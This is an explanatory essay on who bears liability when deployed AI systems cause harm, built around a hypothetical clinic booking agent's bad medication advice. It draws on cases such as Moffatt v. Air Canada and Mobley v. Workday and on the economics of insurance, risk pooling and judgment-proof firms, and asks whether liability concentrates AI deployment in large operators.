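# Liability for AI Harm and the Concentration of AI Deployment

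## Who pays when a deployed AI system causes harm?

Liability law determines who must pay when an AI system injures people, costs them money or treats them unlawfully. Courts mostly apply rules they developed for careless drivers, faulty machines and badly trained employees, but a few legislatures have begun to add rules specifically for AI.

Liability rules matter beyond individual cases because businesses respond to them. A firm that expects to pay for an AI system's mistakes may test the system more thoroughly, buy insurance, raise its prices or decide not to use AI. These responses may be easier for a firm running ten thousand systems than for a firm running one. If so, a rule that protects the public could also concentrate AI deployment among a few firms, though that would depend first on who has to pay for the harm.

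Suppose a small clinic books its appointments through an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A woman uses it to book a visit for her father, who has a sore knee and takes the blood thinner warfarin. The first free slot is nine days away, so she asks whether he can take ibuprofen until then, and the agent replies that he can. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and a week later the father is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. His bills and lost wages come to $100,000.

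This injury involves five parties. The developer built and trained the AI model. The platform runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Often one company is both developer and platform. The clinic is the deployer, the business that puts the AI system to work and controls how it is used. The daughter is the user and the father is the victim, though often one person is both. A software vendor may also act as an intermediary between the platform and the clinic.

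An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear fault in law or compensate anyone, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. Liability has to fall on a person or company instead.

### Grounds for making someone pay

The father's most obvious claim is in negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the American version, he must show that the clinic owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach in fact caused the injury, that the two were closely enough connected for the law to hold the clinic responsible, and that he suffered damage. The clinic plainly owes its patients care. The dispute would be over breach, including whether anyone at the clinic tested the agent with questions about drugs before patients used it, and whether anyone switched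 off medical answers. If the staff did both and the bad reply still got through, the clinic was not careless, and the father bears the $100,000 himself.

Strict liability removes that defence, so the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Courts have traditionally kept this standard for activities such as blasting. Under negligence, a deployer that takes enough care doesn't have to pay, whereas under strict liability its care only reduces the number of accidents it pays for.

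Product liability applies to whoever made or sold a defective product, so under this theory the father would sue the vendor, the platform or the developer rather than the clinic. Liability is often strict, but American courts commonly ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. They also have not settled when software counts as a product.

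Employers can also be liable for wrongs their workers commit. If a receptionist had carelessly told the daughter that ibuprofen was fine, the clinic would have to pay even if it had trained the receptionist well. This doctrine doesn't cover an AI agent doing the receptionist's job, because it requires a worker who committed a wrong, and software cannot legally commit one. But lawyers also use the word "agent" for any person or company that acts on another's behalf. A software company can be that kind of agent even though its software cannot, and one American lawsuit now depends on this point.

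Often more than one party is at fault. Suppose a jury puts 10% of the fault on the father for ignoring the warning on the packet, 30% on the clinic and 60% on the vendor. Under comparative negligence, the father can recover $90,000 of his $100,000 loss. A few American states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault on his side leaves him with nothing. Where he can recover, several liability means the clinic owes $30,000 and the vendor $60,000, while joint and several liability lets him collect the whole $90,000 from either of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the defendant with 98% has much less money. Many states limit joint and several liability to defendants whose share of the fault passes a threshold, commonly around half.

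AI makes these percentages less predictable. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans on a paid survey site to act as jurors in short written cases, including one about a weight-loss plan that went wrong. About a third put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear fault and asked for the percentages again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. That range is very wide, and people reading short cases alone at home may not judge as a jury would after a trial. Still, a victim's share of fault reduces the compensation, so even a modest shift of this kind would leave some of the loss with the father.

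### Where the loss lands now

The clearest ruling against a deployer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. This contradicted the airline's policy page, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

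Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, and the airline gave no information about how it worked. Rivers found the airline careless because the chatbot contradicted the policy page and the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one against the other. If other courts reason this way, negligence will come close to strict liability for any deployer whose chatbot gets a plain fact wrong.

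The Air Canada ruling may not carry over to other cases. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes in *It was my chatbot not me*, and its rulings do not bind the courts. The decision also does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, as the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution*. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never filed them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

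In the American case, the only defendant is Workday, the company that sold the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued it for discrimination. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies.

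In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against the software vendor Workday proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she reasoned that a company can become an agent when employers give it a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she asked Workday's counsel about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor knows this, but the employers using the tool do not. Counsel accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would require them to know, so without liability for agents, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also repeated the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring, so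 under her order the vendor may have to pay as well as the employer.

That ruling addressed only the allegations, and the court has still not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must opt into (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 she let claims under California law and the federal disability statute continue (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

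Workday responded on 10 November 2026 by asking Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse further classes that by its own account could include millions of applicants. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which the news site Bot Mutiny based on the filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It contends that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

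The case already shows why a vendor is an attractive defendant. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and an applicant who wanted to challenge the same tool employer by employer would need to file hundreds of lawsuits.

Colorado has tried to settle by statute how liability is split between the developers and deployers of AI systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). When someone sues for discrimination in such a decision, developers and deployers are liable in proportion to their relative fault. A developer is liable only to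 the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract clauses by which a developer or deployer makes the other pay for its own discrimination, which stops a strong supplier from using its contract to shift that loss to a weak customer.

None of this would help the father, because the fault-sharing rule covers only discrimination claims and the act creates no new right to sue. The act's definition of a consequential decision also leaves out routine scheduling. The Colorado rule might apply to a clinic whose agent turned disabled patients away, but ordinary negligence law would govern a clinic whose agent gave bad advice about ibuprofen.

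The European Union has placed more of the liability on makers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its strict liability standard, under which an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

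For AI, the important change is that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers under recital 13, which DataGuidance's *EU* notice on the directive singles out. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, which predates the final version, lists the other firms in the chain, such as importers, distributors and providers of related services. A clinic that merely uses an AI agent is none of these, but according to a compliance summary, the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, it could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially altered the agent and put the altered version into service.

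The chart also shows that although several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, a small maker of a software component may agree by contract that the manufacturer of the final product will not seek reimbursement from it. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that businesses cannot use such contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, so a liability cap in an AI supplier's terms only shifts the loss among the firms.

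A European patient could also sue the clinic under national negligence law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such suits easier. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. A patient who sues a deployer must therefore prove fault under existing national rules.

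The father can seek compensation from several parties, but he will probably start with the clinic, because he knows its name and it owed him care. He may not know which company built the model, and to recover from that company he would need to show that the product was defective, probably with an expert to explain how. The clinic can then try to recover from its vendor, as far as its contract allows. Self-driving vehicles are a partial exception, since some jurisdictions specify in advance who pays.

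### What insurance takes over

Few clinics keep $100,000 aside for a claim like this, so they buy liability insurance. The clinic pays a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. It also pays the first part of any loss, up to an amount called the deductible (D). The insurer pays no more than the policy's limit (M). In a simple policy whose limit applies on top of the deductible, if a loss L is greater than D, the insurer pays the smaller of L − D and M, and the clinic pays the rest.

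Suppose the clinic's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $60,000 limit, and a court orders the clinic to pay the full $100,000. The insurer pays $60,000. The clinic pays the first $10,000 and the last $30,000, which is above the limit, for a total of $40,000. This assumes the policy covers AI mistakes.

If the clinic cannot find $40,000, the father will not be fully compensated. If it can, it will still have to renew its policy, and the insurer may charge more because the clinic's booking agent has put someone in hospital. The clinic might pay the higher premium, go back to a receptionist, or hand its bookings to a company that runs the same agent for five thousand clinics and can treat a $100,000 claim as an ordinary cost of business. Making deployers pay could therefore leave fewer small deployers.

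## Why would the same liability cost a large operator less?

A company that runs booking agents for five thousand clinics is subject to the same liability law as a clinic that runs one. If the agents are equally safe, both should expect to pay the same damages per agent in the long run. Liability may still cost the company less per agent because its losses per agent vary less from year to year, it spreads fixed costs over more agents, insurers can learn more from its claims, and it sees enough mistakes to learn how to prevent some future ones.

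### Pooling losses

Suppose each AI system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, which the deployer must pay in full. The expected loss is $1,000 per system per year, whether the firm runs 10 systems or 10,000.

The larger firm's yearly losses are much more predictable, though. The firm with 10 systems has a 99% chance of paying nothing this year and a 1% chance of paying $1 million, which could easily be more than it owns. The firm with 10,000 systems should expect about 10 losses, with a 96% chance of having between 4 and 16. It can budget $10 million and usually be wrong by only a few million.

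The standard deviation measures this spread, which is roughly how far a typical year falls from the average. For the loss per system in a fleet of n systems, it is:

L × √(p(1 − p)) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here L is the size of a loss, p is the yearly chance of one, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two systems, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation of a single system's yearly loss is L × √(p(1 − p)), or about $31,600. The remaining term is the fraction of this that is left after averaging over the fleet. If losses are independent, the fraction is 1/√n, so the standard deviation per system is about $10,000 for the small firm and $316 for the large one, a 32-fold difference.

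The spread matters because a firm has to be able to pay in a bad year. To be 99.9% sure of covering a year's losses, the small firm needs $1 million available, or $100,000 per system. The large firm needs enough for 21 losses, or $2,100 per system. If a firm gives up 5% a year in returns by keeping this money on hand, doing so costs the small firm $5,000 per system and the large one $105. With the expected loss of $1,000 per system included, the same liability costs the small firm $6,000 per system and the large firm $1,105.

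These figures assume that systems fail independently, which is a poor description of AI. Ten thousand copies of an agent that run on the same model can all start giving the same bad answer after one faulty update. If ρ is only 0.01, the small firm's standard deviation rises slightly, to about $10,400, but the large firm's rises tenfold, to about $3,200. The large firm's advantage shrinks from about 32-fold to about 3-fold. Adding more systems would hardly help, because ρ does not shrink as n grows. Even a fleet of a million systems would have a standard deviation of about $3,160.

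A correlation of 0.01 can come from an occasional very bad year. For example, about 7 of the 10,000 systems might cause a loss in 99 years out of 100, and a bad update might raise that to about 325 in the other year. The average is still 10 losses a year. But to be 99.9% sure of covering its losses, the large firm now needs about $35,000 per system instead of $2,100, while the small firm still needs $100,000.

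Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, derive the same floor from the insurer's side. If a common failure occurs in a given year with probability q, the variance of the insurer's average loss is at least q(1 − q) times the square of the gap in average loss between years with a common failure and years without one, however many customers the insurer has. In the example, q is 1% and the gap is about $31,800 per system, which again gives a standard deviation of about $3,160. The value of ρ is an assumption here. Xu and colleagues point out that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet, so nobody can measure it from claims.

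### Fixed costs

Some costs of liability do not depend on how many systems a firm runs. A lawyer has to review the supplier's terms, someone has to test the agent before patients use it, and the firm has to keep records that would satisfy a court. If this comes to $50,000 a year, a firm with 10 systems pays $5,000 per system and a firm with 10,000 pays $5. The gap is about five times the expected loss, and correlation does not narrow it.

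Defending a lawsuit can also cost less per claim for an operator that faces many of them. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013), written for the National Center for State Courts, models the cost of a case from the hours lawyers spend on each task and the rates they charge. Discovery and trial are the most expensive stages in every category of case, according to IAALS's *Study on Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013). In discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions. For the clinic, this would mean hiring an expert to explain why its agent approved ibuprofen for a man on warfarin. An operator that faces ten such claims a year can use the same lawyers and much of the same expert's work in all of them.

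The best evidence on how compliance costs vary with size comes from regulation rather than lawsuits, and it complicates the arithmetic above. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, uses data on occupations to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on compliance work. That share is about 47% higher for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms, and about 18% higher than for large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Fixed costs can explain why the burden falls as a mid-sized firm grows, but not why it is lightest for the smallest firms. To explain that, Trebbi and Zhang point to rules that exempt small firms and to uneven enforcement.

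According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute (2024), costs that rise with size give firms a reason to stay small, while costs that fall with size favour large firms and keep new ones out. Liability for accidents probably fits the second group better than regulation does, because a legislature can exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees from a reporting rule, but ordinary negligence law has no such threshold. The father in the ibuprofen case can sue a clinic of any size.

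### Records that insurers trust

An insurer usually starts with a price for a whole class of similar customers and then adjusts it for the customer's own history. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, call this experience rating. The basic formula, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out, is

rate = Z × (customer's own average loss) + (1 − Z) × (class rate)

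Z is the credibility of the customer's record, from 0 to 1. A common rule is Z = √(claims/1,082), with Z set at 1 for customers with 1,082 or more claims.

The figure of 1,082 claims comes from a choice about precision. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, explain that actuaries often want a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of the true average. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance of their number equals its average, so the standard deviation for n expected claims is √n. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Setting 5% of n equal to 1.645 × √n gives n = (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082. With only 10 expected claims, the chance of being within 5% is 12.56%.

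A firm with 10 claims therefore gets a Z of about 0.096. Suppose the class rate is $1,000 per system and this firm's own losses have averaged $500. Its rate will be 0.096 × $500 + 0.904 × $1,000, or $952. A firm with the same average and 1,082 claims would pay $500. The first firm may be just as safe, but it has too few claims for an insurer to be confident of that.

When insurers charge small firms a class rate, careful firms subsidise careless ones, so insurance doesn't become more expensive for small firms in general. But the careful firms are the ones the public would want to keep in the market, and they have less to gain from being careful.

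Size helps less with rare, large losses. If each system has a 0.1% yearly chance of a claim, the firm with 10 systems would need about a thousand years to collect 10 claims. The firm with 10,000 systems would collect 10 in one year, but it would need 108 years to reach the required 1,082. The requirement also grows when claims vary in size. By the formula in the actuarial textbook, if the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their average, an insurer needs ten times as many claims, or 10,820, to trust a customer's total losses. Credible records are mostly an advantage for operators with many small claims, such as wrong refunds or missed bookings.

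Claims data also goes out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may come from a very different product. They expect private claims data to lose its value quickly and want insurers to use test results and usage logs as well when setting prices. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have an interest in this approach succeeding. It would still help small firms, because an insurer can test one system as thoroughly as it can test ten thousand.

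Xu and colleagues tried a version of this on 25,000 simulated tasks. When the insurer charged every customer of an AI product the same price, its average pricing error was $17,700 per task, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. When it set prices using the customer's type of business and the log of what the agent did, the average error fell to $569. The researchers had no real claims to use, so they generated the losses from their own rules, and the improvement in practice could be much smaller. Their method also requires an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, so that its logs can be compared with those of other agents. A clinic's booking agent might qualify, but a general assistant with access to everything would not.

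### Data that prevents harm

So far the expected loss has been $1,000 per system for everyone. A large operator may also be able to reduce it.

Suppose near misses are a hundred times as common as losses. The firm with 10,000 systems will have about 1,000 near misses a year, and someone who reads the logs has a good chance of noticing that the agent keeps approving painkillers for people on blood thinners. The firm with 10 systems will have about one. Suppose also that a $50,000 fix would prevent 10% of losses. It would save $100 per system a year, or $1 million for the large firm and $1,000 for the small one, so only the large firm will pay for it.

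Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, expected the operator of a self-driving fleet to have this kind of advantage because it would have the data to warn of an imminent accident. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence from software agents. Using 1,000 real logs of coding agents, they simulated a rule that sends an action for review, or into a sandbox, when the expected saving exceeds the cost. The average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%. However, the warning signal was fairly weak. On a larger set of 5,000 logs, their score identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

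Unlike pooling risk, learning from logged errors reduces the number of people hurt, so a rule that took this advantage away from large operators could lead to more deaths. But the advantage goes to whoever reads the logs, which need not be the liable firm. If five thousand independent clinics use one vendor's agent, the vendor can see the bad answers from all of them and correct them for every clinic at once.

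Insurers can play the same role. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which collected insurers' malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to work out safer practices. Deaths fell sharply, premiums came down and cover became easier to get. The anaesthetists did not have to merge into one large practice, but competing insurers had to be persuaded to share their files.

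### Buying a place in the pool

The main reply to the pooling argument is that small firms can buy insurance. If a thousand firms with 10 systems each buy cover from the same insurer, the insurer has a pool of 10,000 systems, and its losses are as steady as the large operator's. It needs the same $2,100 per system in available funds. If it charged only for the expected loss and the cost of those funds, each small firm would pay $1,105 per system instead of carrying the risk itself at a cost of $6,000, and the advantage of size would disappear. Liability policies also commonly cover legal defence, which spreads that cost in the same way.

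Correlated losses make the cover expensive, but they do not defeat this reply. In the example with one terrible year in a hundred, the insurer needs about $35,000 per system and has to charge about $2,750. The large operator also faces correlated losses across its own fleet, so it has little advantage over the insured small firm. It might do worse if it runs a single model everywhere while the insurer's customers use several, although Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

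The answer then depends on how far the actual price is above the fair one. Insurers call this gap the loading, and it covers administration, sales, profit and the cost of funds. American health insurance gives an idea of how the loading varies with size. *How do health insurance loading fees vary by group size?* (2011), a study of employers' health plans, puts it at about 34% for firms with up to 100 employees, 15% for firms with between 100 and 10,000, and 4% for larger ones. At those rates, insuring an expected loss of $1,000 per system would cost the smallest firms $1,340 and the largest $1,040.

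A $300 gap is a real disadvantage, but it is much smaller than the gap of nearly $4,900 between two firms that carry their own risk. Its size also depends partly on the law. Before 2000, South African health schemes open to the public could charge individuals and small groups more than large groups. New rules then required the schemes to accept every applicant and charge everyone in a plan the same rate. According to *The role of insurance in the achievement of universal coverage*, this ended the practice without making the schemes financially unsustainable.

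Health insurers, however, have millions of similar claims to work from, while AI insurers have very few. Galasso and Luo warned that in the early years of a technology the insurance market may be undeveloped or missing, and that even a mature market can charge premiums high enough to keep small firms out. Simkovic (2018) points out in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that insurers generally prefer risks that are specific and easy to measure from past data. Some have already begun excluding AI from their ordinary policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), an executive at the insurance broker Aon describes how an insurer may cope with one customer's enormous loss and still not know how to price the failure of a model that thousands of its customers use.

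Even fairly priced insurance would leave the small firm with some costs. It would still have to test its agent, keep records, and pay the deductible and any damages above the policy limit. Galasso and Luo add that a lawsuit takes up employees' time and damages the firm's reputation even when the insurer pays the whole award.

### Being worth suing

Size has one clear disadvantage, because people prefer to sue defendants who can pay. Lawyers call this the deep-pocket problem. In the 1980s, for example, DuPont supplied raw material to Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants. When the implants went wrong, patients sued Vitek, which filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many of them then sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants, won every case, but that it took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

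Wider evidence supports this pattern. Simkovic cites research finding that plaintiffs pursue wealthy institutions more often than individuals who may be unable to pay, and a study of Texas malpractice cases in which settlements rarely exceeded the defendant's insurance limits. Galasso and Luo mention a study finding that patent plaintiffs target firms with plenty of cash. A large operator may therefore face claims that nobody would bother to bring against a small one.

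It is less clear that juries make wealthy defendants pay more once they are in court. A mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested this indirectly. In two of their cases, a fake kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, most participants had put none of the fault on the deployer. The researchers then taught some of them about joint and several liability and showed them the sums on an on-screen calculator. These participants could now give the victim a solvent defendant by moving one point of blame to the deployer.

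Participants who learned about the rule were an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the deployer at fault than those who learned only about proportionate rules, with a 95% range from 6.4 points less likely to 7.5 points more likely. A version of the rule that applied only to defendants with at least 51% of the fault had a larger estimated effect, 6.8 points, but its range also included zero.

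This is weak evidence against the deep-pocket theory. The ranges are consistent with a modest effect, and the researchers did not tell participants how much money anyone had, because real courts generally keep that from juries. Real jurors can often guess, though, when the defendant is well known. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hans, who found no support for the simple version of the theory. The jurors Hans studied held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of injured people. A small clinic is often a corporation too, so jurors might hold it to the same higher standard as a large operator.

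Wealthy defendants probably pay more mostly because they are sued more often and settle for more. If every victim of the large fleet sued but only half of the small firm's victims did, the large operator's expected loss would be $500 per system higher. That is more than the $300 it would save on insurance at the health insurers' rates, but only a tenth of what it saves by spreading the $50,000 fixed cost. The large operator therefore still pays less per system if the small firm takes the same precautions and can pay what it owes. But a small firm with $100,000 and no insurance can lose only $100,000 of a $1 million claim, so its liability may cost less than the large operator's.

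## In other industries, did liability move risky work to large firms or small ones?

Liability has moved risky work in both directions. Some hazardous work moved to small firms when liability rose but nobody checked whether firms could pay. When Texas made oil producers show that money would be available to clean up their wells, many small producers left, and larger firms took over most of their production.

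### Firms with little to lose

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. If it goes bankrupt, its victims can collect from the company but usually not from its owners. The owners therefore have little financial reason to worry about damages that exceed the company's assets.

Suppose an AI system has a 0.4% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, and a precaution costing $400 a year cuts that chance to 0.1%. A firm that runs 10,000 systems and pays every claim would buy the precaution, because it reduces expected damages from $4,000 to $1,000 per system a year. Including the precaution, the firm's expected cost is $1,400 per system a year.

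A firm with 10 systems, $100,000 in assets and no insurance can lose only $100,000. Its expected loss per system is about $400 a year without the precaution and $100 with it, so it won't spend $400 on the precaution to save $300. It causes four times as many accidents per system as the large firm, but each system costs it $1,000 a year less to run. The victims bear the remaining $3,600 of expected damage per system.

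This firm has little reason to buy insurance either. An insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 per system even if the firm took the precaution, while the risk costs the firm only $400. It also doesn't have to keep $1 million on hand for a bad year or spend $50,000 a year on testing and records. Those costs put a small firm far behind a large one only if the small firm expects to pay for the harm it does.

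Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, model this problem for a whole industry. In their model, a firm that causes an accident pays the damages or everything it is worth, whichever is less. Each firm spends on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. That is enough for society only if the firm is worth at least as much as the damages from the worst possible accident. They conclude that if large firms are no better than small ones at production or at preventing accidents, liability itself gives small firms an advantage.

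The economist Beard argued in 1990 that a judgment-proof firm might take enough care, or even too much, because if it goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. The small firm in the example has about a 4% chance of failing in a year, so a dollar of precaution costs its owners about 96 cents. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that it costs them the full dollar, because they can pay spare money out as dividends before anything goes wrong. They also find that market power doesn't solve the problem, because although a monopolist has more to lose, in their model it always either takes too little care or charges too much.

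### Small firms in hazardous industries

The best-known evidence that liability moves risky work to small firms comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990). *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* studies hazards that cause disease long after exposure, such as dangerous substances at work. Damages can be enormous by the time the injuries appear, so a large company has a reason to hand the dangerous task to a separate small firm, which may have little money or may have closed before anyone falls ill.

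Using data from 1967 to 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, reports that greater exposure to liability tended to bring more small firms into a wide range of hazardous industries.

Hamilton accepts the pattern but not the explanation. He models an industry in which every firm can pay in full and shows that higher liability can still bring in new firms if it makes large-scale production more expensive. In one of his examples, a firm with output y must pay b + βy² after an accident, and the second term grows faster than output. The cheapest size for a firm is then √(b/β), which halves if β quadruples. If higher prices also lead customers to buy 20% less, the industry needs 60% more firms to meet demand,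 even though none of them is avoiding liability.

A count of new small firms therefore can't show on its own that companies were escaping liability. Evidence about ownership, such as that from oil shipping, is more revealing. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil and bear the liability for it until delivery, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to put each tanker in its own company, so that a spill would cost them only one ship.

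Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of those eleven years came before the act, so other causes may account for much of the rise. The rise also isn't growth in small business in the ordinary sense, since one owner can control fifty single-ship companies.

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and organizational choice*, found that oil companies instead contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989 and liability rose. Brooks's explanation is that contractors with little to lose are careless, and their accidents can create new liability costs that may outweigh what the company saved by hiring them.

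The earlier numbers show how this could happen. A company that runs its own systems carefully pays $1,400 per system. A judgment-proof contractor could do the work for $400, leaving $3,600 of expected damage unpaid. If courts make the hiring company cover half of that damage, contracting out costs it $2,200. Contracting out saves the company money only if its share is below about 28%. On this account, how much work moves to judgment-proof firms depends on whether victims can still recover damages from the hiring company.

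The two accounts of oil shipping are hard to reconcile fully. Oil companies may have hired fewer outside carriers while the carriers divided up their fleets, and companies may not have done what they announced in 1990.

### Protecting the parent company

A US Supreme Court ruling allows a cleaner test of what happens when a parent company no longer has to pay for a subsidiary's risky business. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites, makes a site's owners and operators pay for its cleanup. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can be more than a subsidiary is worth. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay the rest. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others did so only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in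 *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

Parent companies in some parts of the country thus gained protection that those elsewhere already had. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) compares the two groups' plants, using federal emissions data on 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, toxic emissions to the ground rose by about 5–9% at the newly protected companies' plants relative to the others. Efforts to cut pollution by changing the production process fell by 15–17%.

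Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, and no robust sign that companies had moved pollution between their plants. The plants seem to have done the same work less carefully. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries and in parents close to financial distress, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

The effect was also particularly strong where the parent was publicly traded, so the problem is not limited to small businesses. It depends on how much money the law can reach, and a large company can own the plant, take the profits and leave the liability in a subsidiary with few assets. Akey and Appel did not study whether the ruling changed the number or size of firms.

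### Texas oil producers and the bond

The best evidence on who does the risky work comes from Texas, where oil producers were already liable for their old wells but often could not pay.

When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it, sealing the hole so that oil, gas and salt water cannot leak into drinking water. If the owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the well is called an orphan and the state has to pay. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) describes how easily producers could leave this cost to the state. A producer with a clean record for four years could pay the state $100 a year instead of providing financial security. For another $100 a year, a producer could put off plugging an idle well indefinitely.

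As output from their wells fell, producers sold them to firms with lower and lower costs, and the last owner often had no money to plug them. In a few cases, firms bought idle wells, sold the equipment, closed down and left the unplugged wells to the state.

The legislature ended this arrangement in 2001 and required every producer to provide a bond, a letter of credit or cash. A bond is a financial company's promise to pay the state, up to a set amount, if the producer fails to clean up. The producer pays for this promise every year. A producer could post $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 100 and $250,000 for more. Until September 2004, it could instead pay a nonrefundable yearly fee of 12.5% of the required bond.

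These were large sums for the smallest firms. A fifth of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $26,600 a year, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's study of the rule. The 12.5% fee on a $25,000 bond is $3,125, more than a tenth of that revenue, though a firm with a single 3,000-foot well could pay as little as $750. Either amount would be very small for a producer in the largest fifth, with revenue above $1 million.

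Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effect of Texas's bond requirement by using its staggered introduction. The state began enforcing the requirement in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence. The regulator assigned renewal months based on when each firm had first filed, so firms could not choose to comply last. In autumn 2002, for example, some producers had bonds and others did not yet need them, although all faced the same oil price. Any difference that appeared as firms reached their renewal month was therefore probably due to the bond.

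This works only if the firms that renewed in March resembled those that renewed in October. Boomhower found no significant difference between the twelve groups in average output or number of leases. He also found no sign, in the number of firms due for renewal, that anyone had manipulated the dates.

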